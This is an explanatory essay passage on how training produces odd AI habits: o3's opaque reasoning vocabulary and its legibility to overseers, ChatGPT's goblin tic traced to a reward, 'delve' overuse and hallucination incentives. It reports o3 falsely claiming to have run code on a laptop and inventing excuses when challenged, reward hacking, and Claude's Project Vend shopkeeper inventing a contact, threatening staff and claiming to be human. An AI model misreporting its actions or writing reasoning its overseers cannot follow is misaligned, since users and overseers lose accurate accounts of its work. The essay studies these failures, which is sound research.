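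The concession changes what we can learn about RL from o3. Prior erosion is supposed to result from outcome-based RL, which does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning in English. But the most famous examples come from the finished o3, after OpenAI had trained its reasoning by imitation. If Schoen is right, the repetition is closer to a reward artifact, because it depends on one stage of training. Capabilities RL would then explain the milder changes, which are an odd vocabulary and a shift in what some of its words refer to. One critic of Schoen's broader position does not find these changes mild. The critic agrees that the repetition looks useless, but still finds the earlier transcripts harder to read than the reasoning of any other developer's model.

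### Do the words do any work?

If the odd words help o3 reach correct answers, outcome-based RL would have favored them, and removing them might make the model less capable. If they have no effect on its answers, a developer could train them away without that loss.

As an experiment, one user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku puzzle and scattered some of the model's odd words through the request, including "disclaim vantage overshadow overshadow". o3 started designing the puzzle without commenting on them. When the user substituted unrelated strings such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on the phrase and decided that it was probably a stylistic choice. The user tentatively concluded that the odd words act as padding, which pushes the network's internal state in some simple direction but has no meaning or grammar.

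The result weakened when someone else repeated the trial. Given the same "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned only aiming for a more "glitchy feel". When the prompt used near-synonyms of o3's odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", o3 briefly and wrongly noted that the user had talked about renouncing references. A glitch-themed sudoku is also a more natural request than a disclaim-themed one, so o3 had a reason to respond to "glitch" unrelated to any private vocabulary. Both experimenters saw only summaries of the reasoning, which could easily omit a remark about nonsense in the prompt.

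Schoen's more basic objection is that a user's request and the model's reasoning are in separate channels, and training can teach a model to treat the same word differently in each. "Vantage" could serve a purpose in the reasoning and still mean nothing to o3 in a prompt.

Another user's experiment partly avoids this problem. The user gave o3 a phrase made up of eight of its own odd words, beginning with "marinade parted illusions", and told it to keep thinking until it had worked out the meaning. o3 counted letters, tried synonyms and looked for simple ciphers. Partway through, it repeated a 14-word string of the same words 14 times, added "(lol)", and went back to looking for ciphers. It never connected the phrase with this repetition, although both the analysis and the repetition were in the same channel. This makes it less likely that o3 has definitions for these words that it could consult.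 The words could still be useful, just as "um" helps speakers show that they haven't finished, even if they don't notice saying it and couldn't define it.

In the published transcripts, o3 sometimes uses "overshadows" in roughly its normal sense, as when a developer's instruction "overshadows user instruction", and sometimes uses "overshadow" as a noun, as in "They may test overshadow". One reader took this as a sign that the word has a meaning for o3, and noted that "illusions" and "marinade" never change form to fit a sentence. But "overshadow" and "overshadows" are different tokens to o3, with no parts in common, so training could have made one strange without affecting the other.

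A much better test would be to delete the odd words partway through a chain of thought, let o3 continue, and see whether it gets more answers wrong. Outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI hides the reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't let users make chosen tokens less likely in its reasoning models. Its openly released model gpt-oss-120b would have been a good substitute, but Schoen and colleagues did not find the vocabulary in it.

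People have therefore argued from other models and other habits. *Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained with RL were just as accurate after researchers roughly halved how often the models interrupted themselves with words like "Wait". But Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that some open models solve more problems when a row of meaningless dots follows the question, so text can be useful to a model without meaning anything. An earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 benefits from unreadable reasoning is now in doubt, because nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, got readable reasoning from the model by using a different hosting company. The researcher who reported the earlier finding accepted that a faulty setup had contaminated it, but still thinks that models get some use out of unreadable text.

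Schoen and the critics disagree less about o3 than their exchanges suggest. Schoen thinks the exact repetitions almost certainly do nothing, and the critics agree. Schoen is equally sure that some other uses of the words do matter, such as a remark that the watchers might check. They still dispute the cases in between, such as the "vantage illusions parted" that o3 wrote between two steps of a chemistry problem.

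### Language drift

Words can change without becoming more useful. 1a3orn gives the example of people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would probably change even if the changes did not suit the island. Some of o3's odd words may have started from ordinary uses. In one transcript from before safety training, o3 predicts that ChatGPT "might disclaim and say cannot know" when asked whether it is being tested. "Disclaim" here is close to its dictionary sense, and chatbots often issue disclaimers.

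Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let P be the distribution of chains of thought and answers that people would write for a question x, and let π be the model's distribution. They define language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

RL that rewards only correct answers raises the probability of the correct answer y, which is a sum over all the possible chains of thought z:

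π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The reward depends only on whether the model reaches the right answer, whichever chain of thought it uses. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under this kind of RL has no upper limit. SFT does limit drift, because the model must keep giving reasonable probabilities to a fixed set of examples. They also prove that for any cap on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher reward.

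These theorems establish less about o3 than they may seem to, because their definition of drift also counts a loss of variety. Suppose half of people solve a problem one way and half another, and a model that always writes ordinary English uses one of these solutions 99.9 percent of the time. Its drift is about 2.8. If the other solution's share falls to one in a million, drift rises to about 6.2, and it grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

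The theorem about caps has a similar weakness. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the extra drift can come entirely from the model growing more certain about the answer, with no change to its chain of thought. They reply that if reasoning that would lead people to a wrong answer leads the model to the right one, its meaning must have changed. That is reasonable for problems that people cannot solve, but less convincing when the model has only become more reliable at ordinary ones.

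The limit on SFT is also compatible with Schoen's account of the safety stage, because the limit depends on how far the training examples are from human writing. Imitating examples full of filler could still take a model far from English. Sullivan and Koller exclude the repeated tokens that models produce when they exploit a flawed reward, and focus on language that is new but internally coherent. "Redwood" fits that description much better than "disclaim disclaim illusions."

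Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more relevant than their theorems. Drift appeared when RL had to teach a model something that the base model could not already do, and runs with the same starting model and data developed different mannerisms. That would explain why "marinade" seems so arbitrary. But drift does not explain why the vocabulary became so conspicuous in o3 in particular, or why repetition increased during a stage of imitation. 1a3orn also argues that if the changes were only drift, training a model to keep to ordinary language should not make it perform worse, whereas DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the same result to support their theorem about caps, though they are not sure that mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it too.

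### Useful shorthand

Perhaps the new usages made o3 better at its tasks. Schoen compares the reasoning from before safety training to quick notes on a phone, written in a personal shorthand that has changed over the years until nobody else can read it. Such notes are still a kind of English, and they mean something to their writer. Using "Redwood" to mean safety testing in general would fit this kind of shorthand.

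If o3 was thinking in these words, deleting them should hurt its performance a lot. 1a3orn adds that the words should then follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern found in all human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Both predictions are still unconfirmed. 1a3orn doubts that a private language would help much, because English can already express a huge range of fine distinctions, and says that when people retreat into private terms, their thinking is usually muddled.

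Shorthand cannot explain the repetition, because writing "illusions" several times in a row saves no space. 1a3orn suggests that the repetition might instead help the model get away from a bad line of thought. A person who is stuck can go for a walk, but a model has to keep producing tokens, so a hundred words of filler might be its only way to take a break. The passage where o3 writes that it is going insane, and then decides to step back, looks like an example of this. But if the safety stage produced most of the repetition, helping o3 solve problems is probably not why it spread.

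A more worrying possibility is that o3 learned to write this way because its overseers could not follow it. The word counts are evidence against this. o3 had most reason to hide something in tests of its alignment, but it used "marinade" less often there than when answering science questions (6,943 times as often as in ordinary text, compared with 8,344 times).

### A flaw in training

The words could also be accidents that training failed to remove. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on leftover habits in chains of thought, argues that such habits can spread just because they happened to accompany a reward. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's method, where 4 of 16 attempts succeed, suppose that a pointless word appears in one success (+1.73) and three failures (−0.58 each). These cancel out, so training makes the word neither more nor less likely. If it appears in two successes and two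 failures, the total is about +2.3, and the model becomes more likely to write it. Over many questions such accidents should mostly average out, but a word that is rewarded by chance early on then appears in more attempts and has more chances to spread. OpenAI has not said how closely its own method resembles this one.

The essay's main evidence is an experiment on loan applications. Researchers used RL to train a model to approve or reject applicants according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. The model wrote out its reasons before each decision and followed its rule 99.5 percent of the time. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers, then made it decide without writing any reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6 percent of the time, or 81.3 percent when the prompt did not ask for an analysis. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary by the end of training. The essay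 attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format, though the reasoning may also have helped the model follow the rule.

A commenter objected that useless text should disappear if the developer penalizes long chains of thought, and the essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used such a penalty when training o3. If it did, the odd words are less likely to be entirely useless, at least those that were already common during capabilities RL.

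Accident explains the repetition and the stock phrases better than it explains "watchers" or "Redwood", which o3 used in fitting places and with a fairly consistent meaning. The explanations can also combine. 1a3orn suggests that a word might first appear by accident, spread because it helps the model when it is stuck, and eventually serve a purpose in its reasoning. Schoen has proposed a similar sequence. In both accounts, RL made the words common, but chance partly determined which words. Nobody has yet identified a reward that favored "marinade", and OpenAI has not released the list of rewards that would let anyone look for one.

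## How did a reward for one writing style spread goblins through ChatGPT?

In late 2025, users noticed ChatGPT using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in its metaphors, so it might call a spreadsheet error a "little goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train a single optional personality. No other word habit has such a well-documented cause, because the investigators could search rewards and training data that outsiders never see.

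### From a complaint to a reward

The investigation began with complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to count those words too. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates, so "goblin" could have gone from 4 responses in a million to 11, or from 4 in a hundred to 11. The company did not find the rise especially alarming.

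OpenAI looked again after GPT-5.4, when employees and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time it found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Nerdy's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention creatures.

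Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives their relative rates:

Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

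The prompt could account for some of this gap, since a model told to be playful will joke more. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's RL outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited.

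Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favored the playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher these answers scored, the result of retraining without the reward, or whether people or a language model produced the scores. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist interviewed for Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), sees the case as reward hacking. He says OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model optimized for a very narrow version of it. Whichever feature the reward favored, responses with goblins scored higher on average, which is enough for RL to make them common.

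OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* and Northeastern Global News report the figures from OpenAI's chart.

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +453% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Slight fall | Below 1 |

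Goblins became rarer in the Professional style and 40 times as common in the Nerdy one. That difference is hard to explain by prior erosion, in which RL in general moves the model away from human text. Someone who saw only the overall trend might have suspected prior erosion, because each new model seemed stranger than the last.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. In the formula for RL with a KL penalty, each prompt has its own best distribution of responses, so a reward given under one prompt changes nothing under another. But a real model uses the same network for every prompt, so an update made under one can change its behavior under the others. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

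That result does not fit well with the figures for the released models, where the rise was far steeper in the Nerdy style than in the default one. The two comparisons may cover different stretches of training, and users' requests differ from training tasks, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Some other influence on responses to every prompt could also have produced the parallel increases. OpenAI's conclusion that the habit transferred from Nerdy training is still the most plausible, though it is unclear how much of the default style's rise the transfer explains.

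In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated when this kind of transfer happens. Using SFT instead of RL, they trained two small open models to mention goblins in answers to ordinary requests, with one fixed system prompt per training run. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Alibaba's Qwen3-4B later mentioned goblins in 56 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread, with goblins 62 percentage points more common under that line than under other prompts.

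Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences a model's behavior under every prompt. Training has widespread effects if it changes this persona, which is more likely when the training prompt calls up a similar character. By that logic, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins should have stayed mostly in conversations with users who chose the Nerdy style.

A further experiment suggests why they might not have. The team first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and it then mentioned them in 46.4 percent of answers under various other prompts. After the team repeated the goblin training under a more specific prompt, the figure rose to 68 percent. Without the first round, the second produced goblins in only 0.4 percent of answers under other prompts. These are averages over three choices of the specific prompt. A habit taught in a narrow setting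 spread much further when the default character already had it. ChatGPT may have been in a similar position, because its other personalities were mentioning goblins before GPT-5.4. But they presumably did so in far fewer than 46 percent of answers, so the experiment shows one way ChatGPT's goblins could have spread but doesn't establish that they spread that way.

### The feedback loop

Training under the Nerdy prompt does not fully explain GPT-5.5. OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company's explanation is a loop that runs through its own training data:

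1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that earn high rewards happen to contain a creature.
3. RL makes such responses more likely, so creatures appear in more of the outputs that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for SFT.
5. A model trained to imitate the examples produces creatures more readily, and its outputs can supply the next set of examples.

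The reuse compounds the effect of the reward. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that RL multiplies the odds of a goblin by five each time the company trains a new model. If every model starts with a goblin in 1 response in 1,000, each will finish at about 5 in 1,000. If each model instead starts where the previous one finished, the third will reach about 11 percent. Imitation can also preserve the habit after the developer removes the reward, because the goblins are now in the training examples.

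The audit directly supports the first part of the loop. For the rest, OpenAI reports finding many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but doesn't say what share of the data they made up or how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

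### Why creatures?

The reward could only reinforce things the model already wrote at least occasionally. Puns, mock-scholarly footnotes and jokes about science fiction would also have undercut pretension, and OpenAI does not explain why the model came to favor creatures instead. The most likely reason is that it had already learned creature jokes from people.

ChatGPT used both "goblin" and "gremlin" before GPT-5.1. The linguistics blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (Ace Linguist, 2026) dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats to November 2024 and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The blogger associates the words with casual conversation and with Tumblr, where users call themselves gremlins and "art goblins". Tumblr's owner reportedly agreed in 2024 to supply posts to OpenAI for training, but the blogger could not establish whether they arrived early enough to affect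 the model. Programmers also have a tradition of joking about such creatures. An early Unix manual described a gnome deep in the system gathering the characters that users typed. A nerdy mentor who blames a goblin for a bug is therefore a recognizable kind of person.

The search of GPT-5.5's data also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The persona explanation predicts a cluster like this, because someone who jokes about goblins is more likely than most people to mention raccoons. But a reward that favored whimsical creatures in general could have produced the same cluster, so the cluster is only modest evidence that the model was drawing on a character.

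The habit also depended heavily on context. Shortly before OpenAI published its findings, one user asked several GPT models to name a creature starting with G. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The user took this and similar results as evidence against a training artifact, reasoning that a model trained to favor "goblin" would favor it here too. But the reward had acted on playful explanations that used goblins as metaphors, and a quiz question doesn't call for a metaphor, so simple tests of a word can miss a reward artifact.

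### What made chatbots "delve"?

Researchers were studying ChatGPT's overused words well before the goblins appeared. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words whose use had spiked for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in four years. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia and other likely training text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the word frequencies in its training text.

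Juzek and Ward suspected that the people who rate answers during training prefer such words. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them, but found no significant preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with chatbots.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), a better-designed follow-up, compared Meta's Llama 3.2 base model with its Instruct version, which Meta had also trained on human preferences. Each model was given the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and wrote the rest. Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" about 84 times as often. Juzek and Ward then generated many versions of the same abstracts and paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words Instruct overused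 and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between them. Participants picked the version with more of those words in 52.4 percent of the 4,039 usable choices.

Even this weak preference could have a large effect. A reward model fitted to those choices in the usual way would score the rich version higher by ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. Under the formula for RL with a KL penalty, that difference multiplies the rich version's odds by about 2.6 if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and by about 122 if β is 0.02. The calculation applies to whole abstracts that differ in several words, so it doesn't predict how much more often any single word would appear.

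"Nuanced" is an exception. Its use rose more than that of any other word, yet people chose the rich version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" had. If so, the participants' tastes may differ from those of the raters whose preferences helped train Llama. Instruct has also had other training that the base model lacks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

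Two later studies help show how general the mechanism is. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found that GPT-4.1-mini overused verbs meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the languages. This suggests that training favors a manner of writing more than particular words, though the study compares the model only with human text and so cannot show which stage of training is responsible. *Not X, but When* (2026) found 2.38 to 8.68 uses of a contrastive Mandarin construction per 10,000 characters in commercial models, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Ten of twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5. Only two of the five open model families included versions trained on preferences, but the result suggests that preference training does not automatically produce such tics. The particular data and rewards probably matter, as they did for the goblins.

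In their research on "delve", Juzek and Ward could run experiments on preferences but could not inspect the rewards behind any commercial model. OpenAI inspected the reward in its goblin investigation but has published no experiment that isolates its effect. Both investigations suggest that training turned a modest preference for a style into a conspicuous habit.

### How far the explanation extends to o3

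Goblins and "delve" appeared in answers, which developers score for style. o3's "marinade" and "illusions" appeared in its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI had said of the earlier o1 that it could not train user preferences into that reasoning. If the same was true of o3, raters could not have directly promoted "marinade" by preferring it. A reward on the answers might still have affected the reasoning, much as the Nerdy reward affected responses without the Nerdy prompt. But it is much harder to imagine a style reward that would favor "they parted disclaim marinade" than to see why a reward for playfulness would favor "goblin", which kept its ordinary meaning as it spread.

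The reuse of model outputs as training data fits o3 better than any other part of the goblin case. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins, which shows that a model's tic can end up in the examples a developer trains on. The same may have happened with the filler in o3's safety stage.

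## Why did models claim to have run code on a laptop or to be wearing a blazer?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 told testers that it had run programs on a MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answers. It had no laptop and, in those tests, no tool for running code. That same spring, a Claude model in charge of a small shop promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Unlike "marinade" or the goblins, these claims are worded normally, and a person could have written either of them truthfully.

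### o3's imaginary laptop

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025. Human testers and automated investigators (language models instructed to draw out unusual behavior) held more than 1,000 conversations with it. o3 frequently claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and it defended these claims at length when a user objected. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT".

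In the best-known transcript, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. It gave one and claimed to have checked it with a program, whose supposed output it showed. The number was divisible by 3, but o3 still maintained that it had run the program. It blamed a typing mistake, then a clipboard problem, and said the real prime was lost because it had already closed Python. In another conversation, it claimed to have miscopied a long number because the screen had wrapped the digits onto a second line.

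The excuses are better evidence for the persona explanation than the original claim is. A model could pick up the phrase "I ran this on my MacBook" from programming forums without simulating anyone in particular. But excuses about typing errors, clipboards and closed windows all fit the same sort of person, someone at a desk who has been caught out and would rather blame the equipment. The persona explanation predicts that related traits will appear together like this.

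The 71 transcripts don't show how often o3 told ordinary users it had run code on a laptop, because some of the investigators were looking for strange behavior and ChatGPT users could let o3 run real code. Transluce's comparison between models is more useful. It found that o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented what they could do, and that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were more likely than its GPT-series chat models to falsely claim they had used a code tool.

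This comparison is the main reason to suspect that reasoning training made the habit more common, but it is far from a controlled experiment. The two series differ in data, later training and handling of hidden reasoning, as well as in how much RL they had. Automated investigators also adapt their questions to the replies, so some models may have faced more leading questions than others.

### Which of the proposed causes fit?

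Transluce suggested several causes that could apply to any chatbot. Pretrained models make things up, and human raters may reward a convincing claim that they cannot check. A model may also go along with a user who assumes it can run code. Finally, the tests may have differed too much from training, because o3 could have learned to work with tools that the testers did not give it.

The last of these is plausible for o3, which OpenAI built to use Python in the middle of its reasoning. If o3 often did so during RL, then "I ran this in Python" was often true in training and became false only when the tool was missing. The claim would then be a fairly innocent reward artifact. But OpenAI's tool does not run on a laptop, and using it doesn't require copying digits off a screen. Training with tools might explain why o3 so readily said it had run code, but the detail about the MacBook must have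 come from somewhere else.

Two of Transluce's other suggestions concern reasoning models. One is that OpenAI discards the chain of thought between turns. When a user asks o3 how it found a number, o3 can see the number but no longer has the working that led to it, so it writes a plausible account of what someone in its position would have done. A chat model that works through a problem in its visible answer has less to invent, because the working is still in the conversation.

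This would explain some of the difference between the two series without involving rewards. A developer could test it by keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in place and counting the invented claims again. However, the explanation only covers answers to follow-up questions, because a model that claims in its first reply to have run a program still has its reasoning available.

The other suggestion is that outcome-based RL encourages models to make things up. A model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a calculation, but it sometimes gets full marks for a guess. Transluce added that imagining a code tool may help with some training problems. A model that writes a short program and then predicts its output line by line has worked through the calculation in an orderly way. If the answer is right, the reward makes the whole attempt more likely, including the claim that the program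 ran.

### More answers and more errors on PersonQA

Invented code runs are hard to count consistently, but OpenAI has figures for a simpler kind of invention from PersonQA, its set of questions on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reports how often each model answered correctly and how often it hallucinated, which here means stating something false as fact. The remainder in the table should be mostly questions the model declined to answer. The last column shows each model's score if every wrong answer lost a point.

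| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder | Correct minus hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, yet it also gave more correct answers. OpenAI explains that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some of them accurate and some not, and calls for more research into the cause. The table shows how large this effect is. o3 left far fewer questions unanswered, and of the 29 percentage points of additional answers, 12 were additional correct ones and 17 were additional errors. By accuracy alone, o3 is clearly the better model. If errors cost a point, o1 comes out ahead.

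The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a broader set of short factual questions, where o3 hallucinated on 51 percent and o1 on 44 percent. o1 had declined few of these questions, so o3 could add fewer new guesses.

OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor results to its size, since a smaller model knows less about the world. But the earlier o3-mini was also small, and TechSpot gives its hallucination rate on PersonQA as only 14.8 percent. Both o4-mini and the larger o3 hallucinated far more than their predecessors, so something other than size probably changed between the two generations. It could have been the amount of RL, the rewards or the training that teaches a model to decline, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell these apart. The low rates of o1 and o3-mini show that a reasoning model trained with RL need not hallucinate as often as o3.

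### Why guessing earns more than "I don't know"

In September 2025, five months after o3's release, OpenAI published a more general explanation of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student should always guess. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of being asked for a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

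A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose that a model has probability c of being right and that a wrong answer costs L points. Its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × L

while declining scores zero. A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 points when errors cost nothing. If an error costs one point, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and should still answer. If an error costs three points, it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should decline. In general it should answer only when c is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 75 percent for a penalty of three.

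Most tests of language models impose no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model scores answers on a scale and may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so a method that reduces hallucination can make a model look worse.

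Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and gave no final answer when it judged that its two answers disagreed. This check reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced the number of right ones, because some of the discarded guesses had been correct. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore leave it out.

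The argument so far concerns how developers choose between models, but it applies more directly to RL when the reward uses the same marking scheme. Suppose a model trained by DeepSeek's method makes 16 attempts at a question. One guesses correctly, seven guess wrongly and eight say "I don't know". The correct guess has an advantage of about +3.87, while each wrong guess and each "I don't know" has about −0.26. The eight guesses therefore total about +2.07, and the eight "I don't know" answers total about −2.07. Training makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to say "I don't know", even though seven of the eight guesses were wrong.

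The effect depends on how likely a guess is to be right. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward, and training on them doesn't change the model. Sixteen random guesses at a birthday would include the right date only about 4 percent of the time. Outcome-based RL should therefore teach guessing mainly through problems where a guess has a reasonable chance, such as math problems whose answers are small whole numbers. The habit could then carry over to questions about people, just as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

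OpenAI's figures fit this explanation well, since a model that had learned to guess would decline to answer less often and be both right and wrong more often. But they do not prove it, because OpenAI has not disclosed o3's rewards, and Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under two marking schemes to compare the results. Vempala described the research as "entirely theoretical" in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, though the later version added the experiment with four models. OpenAI says in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

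It is less clear why a model that learns to guess answers would also learn to invent code runs. A program that checks only the final number gives no extra credit for a story about a laptop. The story could become more common because it accompanies confident answers, or because some other grader rewards it. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade several of the benchmarks and may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. A human or model grader that cannot see whether a program ran might well give a higher rating to an answer that claims to have checked its result, and could likewise reward a coding agent for reporting work it had not done. Such rewards would make o3 more likely to claim a check, but they would not require it to mention a MacBook.

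### Invention begins in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has had no RL, will make up certain facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. This suggests that RL did not create hallucination.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half random errors. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

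error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because it trains the model to match the probabilities in the text.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The judge accepts only statements with a probability above 1/364, so it rejects every date, since each has a probability of 1/365. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but true statements make up half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, which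 is almost identical to the model's actual rate of 364/365.

A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but people seldom write that where a birthday would normally go, so the model would match its training text badly and δ would be large. To stop inventing birthdays, a model has to become less like the text it learned from. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues estimate that a base model's hallucination rate will be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

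The proof covers facts such as dates, but something similar probably applies to a model's claims about its own actions. Nearly everyone who wrote "I ran the script" in the pretraining text was a person with a computer. The text contains very few truthful first-person reports by writers who have no body and cannot run anything. A base model asked to continue a report that begins "I ran the script" will therefore write as someone with a computer, and later training has to teach it that the Assistant does not own one.

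Small traces of this remain in ordinary answers. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Chatbots also describe themselves as chuckling at a joke or taking another look at some code. People write this way about these subjects, so models could have learned such phrases from human text without a grader ever rewarding them, and a grader would be unlikely to object to them.

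### The shopkeeper in a blazer

The blazer claim comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work. It had been told in its instructions that it was "a digital agent" and that humans would do the restocking.

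On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius described discussing restocking with a Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, its messages became irritable and it threatened to look for another restocking service. In exchanges overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign the original contract.

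The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noted that the date was April 1. In its private notes, it recorded an imaginary meeting with security where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the puzzled staff and went back to running the shop.

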